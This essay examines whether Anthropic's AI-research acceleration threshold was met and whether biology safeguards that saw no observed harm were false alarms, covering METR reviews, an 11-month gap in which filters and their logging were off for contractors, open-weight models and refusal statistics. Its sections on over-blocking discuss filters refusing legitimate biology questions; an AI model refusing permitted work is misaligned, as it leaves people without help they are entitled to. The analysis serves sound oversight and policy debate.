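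The latest step may have met the economists' condition, even though the average since early 2025 did not. In the newer reports, Anthropic's staff put the gain from the best internal model at 12-fold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the two models are five points apart on the index, a doubling works out to 15% per point, or more if they are closer together. But the staff's self-reports are as doubtful here as in the earlier calculation, and research needs more than researchers' labour.

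Even an acceleration that met the condition might not last. AI may be good at improving one part of the process, such as the programs that run on the chips. If those programs already use half of what the chips can do, they can become at most twice as efficient. Other improvements may work only in larger models, which take more computing power to train. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which computers can easily check, from the broader ones that matter to the economy. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at programming and mathematics without improving that fast at everything else.

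METR reported no sign of major bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. This finding contradicts the sceptics on the most important point for the third step, but according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly publish to help settle the question, including how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running models that do research. These totals would probably reveal less to competitors than the methods Anthropic wants to keep secret.

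### From "not crossed" to "met"

Anthropic's assessments changed a good deal during 2026. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. The September system card for Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained twofold acceleration, although Zvi says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

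Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, went further and said that they appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic has told investors that it did not always notice a significant acceleration at once and might miss one again.

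On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

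The announcement seems to mix caution with salesmanship. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it has a reason to disclose risks early. But investors may also like to hear that a company's products are improving at twice the usual speed. METR's estimate makes the claim more credible, though METR was uncertain whether the true figure was above or below 2.

The July policy includes two commitments that apply only to this threshold. If a model has crossed it and Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report, the company must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. If a model has crossed it or soon will, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, the company promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without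 naming a model that has crossed it or soon will, so it is not obvious which commitments now apply.

In its review of the risk report, METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold but were still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Because the threshold measures the pace of progress, a company progressing at a steady rate could also correctly report that it had not reached the threshold and still be wrong about the danger, if its model was dangerous for some other reason.

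Another organisation can try to estimate whether AI research has sped up twofold over a stated baseline. METR did so with Anthropic's records and came to doubt the company's answer. Andreessen had asked for a testable hypothesis, and this threshold comes closer to one than a judgement that a model could "significantly help" a novice. For now, only people whom Anthropic allows to see its records can test it.

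## Whether safeguards without observed harm are false alarms

Accelerationists can also accuse developers of crying wolf. Developers warned that certain models might help people do terrible things and switched on safeguards, but nothing terrible happened. Accelerationists could argue that people should therefore be less inclined to believe similar warnings about newer models.

Whether this is a sensible way to treat a forecaster depends on what the forecaster said. In Aesop's fable, the boy shouts that there is a wolf, and the villagers can see that there isn't. Suppose he had said instead that he couldn't see the hillside through the fog and was bringing the sheep in for the night. If no wolf came, he would have said nothing false. He might still have been too cautious, and the sheep would go hungry if he did it every night.

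A prediction fails if it gave a harm a high probability and the harm did not occur, even though nothing prevented it. Whether a precaution was justified depends instead on how likely the harm looked at the time and what burdens the precaution imposed.

### Three warnings and what followed

In February 2019, before any developer had a safety framework, OpenAI gave the boldest of the three warnings. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

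This was a fairly good test of the warning. Spam and fake news are common and cheap to produce, so a model that made them much easier to produce should have had noticeable effects within months, even if readers missed some of them. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own model of about the same size, so OpenAI's restriction could hardly have prevented misuse after that. No wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. Propagandists and fraudsters did take up later models, which supports a warning about language models in general, but the warning about GPT-2 itself was close to a false alarm.

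Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company could not rule out that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

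Anthropic has not reported any biological attack involving Claude since then, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices, who had access to Opus 4 among other models, found no detectable gain on its main outcome. In September 2026 the company said that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). That statement was about experts, while Anthropic had aimed the 2025 safeguards mostly at novices, so it is not an admission that the safeguards were a false alarm.

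Anthropic's claim that "we cannot rule it out" is about its own evidence, so the absence of an attack does not make it false. The claim would be false if the company's tests in May 2025 had been good enough to exclude the danger, as the company thought they were for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. The tests could not exclude it because the margin of error in the planning trial extended past the threshold.

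OpenAI took the same kind of precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology. The product could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. OpenAI said at the launch that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards anyway. No published case connects the product to an attack.

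The two activations in 2025 count as little more than one warning. Both companies had the same kind of attacker in mind and relied on similar tests, so if one precaution was unnecessary, the other probably was too. Critics who list them as two separate failures and supporters who cite them as two independent judgements are both double-counting.

The record therefore contains about one failed prediction, from 2019. A critic who uses the crying-wolf argument against the weapons thresholds has to rely on the lack of observed harm since 2025.

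### How much two quiet years count

The weight of a quiet period depends on how many attacks the warning implied. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds between two possibilities. Either there is no danger, or people without safeguards in their way would carry out an average of λ attacks a year. If there is no danger, a quiet period is certain. If there is danger, the chance of no attack in t years is e^(−λt). After t quiet years without safeguards, the probability that the danger is real is therefore

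e^(−λt) / (1 + e^(−λt)).

If the warning meant a 5% yearly rate of attack (λ = 0.05), then after two years without an attack the probability of danger falls from 50% to 47.5% (e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, and 0.905/1.905 is about 0.475). If the warning had meant one attack a year, the probability would fall to 12% (e^(−2) is about 0.135, and 0.135/1.135 is about 0.12).

A working safeguard weakens the test further. If it stops nine attacks in ten, the rate in the formula is a tenth of what it would be without the safeguard.

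| Attacks a year without safeguards | Probability of danger after two quiet years with no safeguard | The same, behind a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.002 | 49.9% | 49.99% |

The bottom row is closest to Anthropic's claims about new kinds of weapon. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts how the company's August report reached a figure of 0.2% a year, which the company considered at the high end. Anthropic put the chance that a given group tries to make such a weapon and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10% each, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5 to 20% a decade. Zvi asks how many groups the company had in mind. Ten groups at the top of all three ranges would give 2% a decade, or the report's 0.2% a year. He thinks the estimate is too low even for a world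 without AI.

Two years without an attack are therefore good evidence against the claim that chatbots would soon cause an epidemic every year, but almost no evidence against a developer's warning if it meant a risk of a few percent a year or less. Without any safeguards, it would take about 44 years without an attack to lower the probability of the 5%-a-year hypothesis from 50% to 10%. For the hypothesis of one attack a year, it would take a little over two.

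Critics can object that nothing could ever prove such a developer wrong, since it can say that its warning was right if an attack happens and that its safeguard worked if none does. They have a point, because under the assumptions in the right-hand column of the table, two years without an attack have a probability of 45% even if the warning of one attack a year was right. But the developer can't cite a quiet period as proof that its filters work either, since such a period is almost as likely if there were no attackers as if the filters stopped them.

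One way to check whether a safeguard is a false alarm is to test claims about what the model can do, which doesn't require waiting for an attack. Anthropic's claims have grown stronger over time. In 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. A good trial could contradict that claim within months. The other way is to look at what people did when the safeguards were missing.

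### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic created one such period by accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging of anything they flagged, so staff could not see what was getting through. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the unsophisticated attackers CB-1 covers.

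After Anthropic found the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). They found no clearly worrying misuse, apart from a handful of conversations that could have been used for either harmful or beneficial purposes.

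Accelerationists can fairly cite this as evidence of how often people with an unfiltered model try to use it to get a weapon. Apparently none of these 50,000 contractors did. With no cases in a group that size, the true rate is probably below 3 in 50,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval). If other users resemble the contractors, as many as 600 in ten million could still try.

The gap is a much weaker test of whether attacks would follow. A would-be attacker had no obvious way of knowing that the filters were off, and the contractors were presumably a small share of Claude's users. If, for illustration, unfiltered access for 50 million people would lead to 0.05 attacks a year, the expected number for 50,000 people over 11 months is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.92, or about 0.00005. Seeing no attacks would then lower a reader's confidence in that rate from 50% to only 49.999%.

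The review could also have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer for one of Anthropic's vendors. Constantin reports that Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers ask models for dangerous biology as part of their work, so the attacker's transcripts would have been hard to tell from the rest. The reviewers read at most 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts that came from red-teaming outside Anthropic's own teams.

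In a smaller breach in April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling company exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for two weeks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. According to Zvi, it also checked the logs and judged the risk low. Too few people were involved for their behaviour to be much evidence of how others would behave.

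Both incidents are more informative about Anthropic than about attackers. For 11 months, the company wrongly believed that its filters covered these contractors. In August it corrected its February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low", and said that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely. Anyone who credits the filters for the lack of observed harm since May 2025 has to allow that they may have been off in other places too.

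Other people use Anthropic's models without the filters, but they are either vetted or using weaker models. In its February report, Anthropic listed a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, a few hundred other exempt users, and US government staff with security clearances. If these people cause no harm, that is mostly evidence that the vetting works. Anyone could use Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released without the ASL-3 filters in October 2025 because it considered the model less capable. Because so many people used it, a lack of observed harm from that model is better evidence about attackers, but only about attackers with a weaker model.

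### Open-weight models as a comparison

Open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, are a broader test. If they are six months behind the best closed models, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, a model about as capable as Opus 4 would have been free to download since roughly November 2025. No published investigation has traced a biological attack to such a model.

This is a better test than the gap in Anthropic's filters, because anyone who wants an unguarded model can find out where to get it. It also weakens the reply that Anthropic's filters prevented the attacks, since an attacker could have avoided them by using such a model. But one year without an attack is still weak evidence. In the earlier calculation, it would lower the probability of danger from 50% to 27% if the warning meant one attack a year, and to 48.8% if it meant a 5% chance of an attack each year.

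The six-month delay may also be wrong for biology, because an open-weight model can match a closed one on general tests and still be worse at virology. Someone who began a plot last winter might have spent months looking for equipment and materials. Nobody keeps records of what people ask a model on their own computers, so a plot that failed early could have left no trace. The comparison also covers only closed models from some months ago, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 is dangerous until someone publishes the weights of a model that is as good at biology.

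If open-weight models match Opus 4 in biology, filters on Opus 4 and models like it now prevent very little, whether or not the original danger was real. Anthropic could then remove the filters without admitting that it had raised a false alarm.

### What over-blocking costs

Unnecessary safeguards matter because they can hinder legitimate use. The clearest example is the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Biologists were therefore inconvenienced so that everyone else could use the model sooner. An outright refusal would have inconvenienced them more, but the system passed blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model in biology.

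Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complained that such filters would stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Cremieux's larger worry was that the same restrictions on every future model would slow the discovery of new treatments for decades. Anthropic soon fixed much of the first problem. The second is harder to dismiss, because even after the August changes the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

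When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% that month, it checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If the new filter did catch them, the blocks it eliminated had been unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard. The company did not publish what share of biology questions the filter blocked before or after the change, so outsiders can't work out how many people those blocks affected.

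A low refusal rate can still put nearly all of the burden on innocent people. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that one version of their filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. If one request in that million is malicious and the filter catches it, about 3,800 harmless requests are refused as well. Whether that is too many depends on what the malicious user could have done with the answer. The refusals are also unevenly spread, because virologists trigger the filter far more often than novelists do.

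OpenAI concedes in *Life science research special access program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work, so it offers vetted customers a less restricted service. Anthropic has a similar programme, which it developed with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Vetted access reduces this friction more for large institutions than for small ones. OpenAI's programme is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which excludes a graduate student using a personal account. Neither company has published an estimate of how much research its filters have delayed.

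Unnecessary safeguards also reduce trust in the developers, though nobody has measured by how much. Wain-Hobson quotes a scientist who told the journal *Science* that he worried companies could decide which research was dangerous and "just shut it down." Researchers who share that worry have less reason to cooperate when a company asks them to help assess a real danger. Wain-Hobson himself fears the opposite mistake. He expects that the first few people to recognise a serious danger would be accused of exaggerating, and that scientists would agree with them only when it was too late. If he is right, developers have even more reason not to claim more than they know.

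Zvi has lost some trust for a different reason. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would reword the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on obvious dangers that their definitions don't cover, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But he no longer takes their policies literally, and a threshold that people don't take literally gives little advance notice of what a company will do.

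### When a developer should lift a safeguard

The best evidence of a false alarm would be a laboratory trial of a current model without filters, large enough to rule out any gain that matters. The 2025 trial with 153 novices could not rule out that models multiplied the success rate by 2.62. If both groups in a trial four times as large succeeded about as often as the 2025 internet group, that upper limit would fall to about 1.8. Whether 1.8 is low enough is a value judgment that the developer should make before seeing the results. If the upper limit fell below the developer's chosen maximum, the developer should conclude that the model does not help novices enough to justify the safeguards, and remove them.

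A cheaper check would be to have independent biologists read a random sample of 3,000 blocked requests on one topic, such as routine comparisons of viral genomes. If none worried them, the true share of worrying requests would probably be below one in 1,000, and the developer should stop blocking that topic unless even one successful misuse could be catastrophic. The developer would need to keep records of blocked requests and have people review them. In its February report, Anthropic said it had scaled back one kind of after-the-fact monitoring, which can show whether people are getting around the filters, because the results had not been useful enough to make it a priority.

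A forecast that gives a date can also be wrong. A developer that expected frequent attacks once a certain ability became widely available should lower its estimate if that ability has been available without safeguards for several years and nobody has used it in an attack. The same evidence should barely change the estimate of a developer that expected one attack in a century.

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a developer lifting a safeguard after the feared misuse did not appear. OpenAI released the model in stages, looked for misuse at each stage, and released the full model when it found no strong evidence of any. This approach was workable because the harms OpenAI feared were individually small, so a mistake would not have been catastrophic. The evidence for lifting a biological safeguard has to come mostly from trials, because even a staged release of a model that might help someone make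 a bioweapon would risk an epidemic.

In later cases, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards. It loosened Fable 5's biology filters because it could separate harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately, but it still considered the model dangerous in the wrong hands. Its newest cyber safeguards, introduced with Fable 5.1, produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now lets users search for software flaws, though not write the code that exploits them. This second adjustment did change what Anthropic allows, but the company did not withdraw its warning about cyberattacks.

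Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have removed a weapons threshold's safeguards from a model after deciding that it had been too cautious. Zvi argues that a company that can never loosen its rules cannot risk making them strict. He also wants companies that change a rule just as a model is about to break it to give much stronger reasons than they usually do. In May 2025, Anthropic said publicly what would let it remove the safeguards from Opus 4. But by February 2026 it was reserving its uplift trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt, so it had stopped running the test most likely to show that its stronger models did not need the safeguards.
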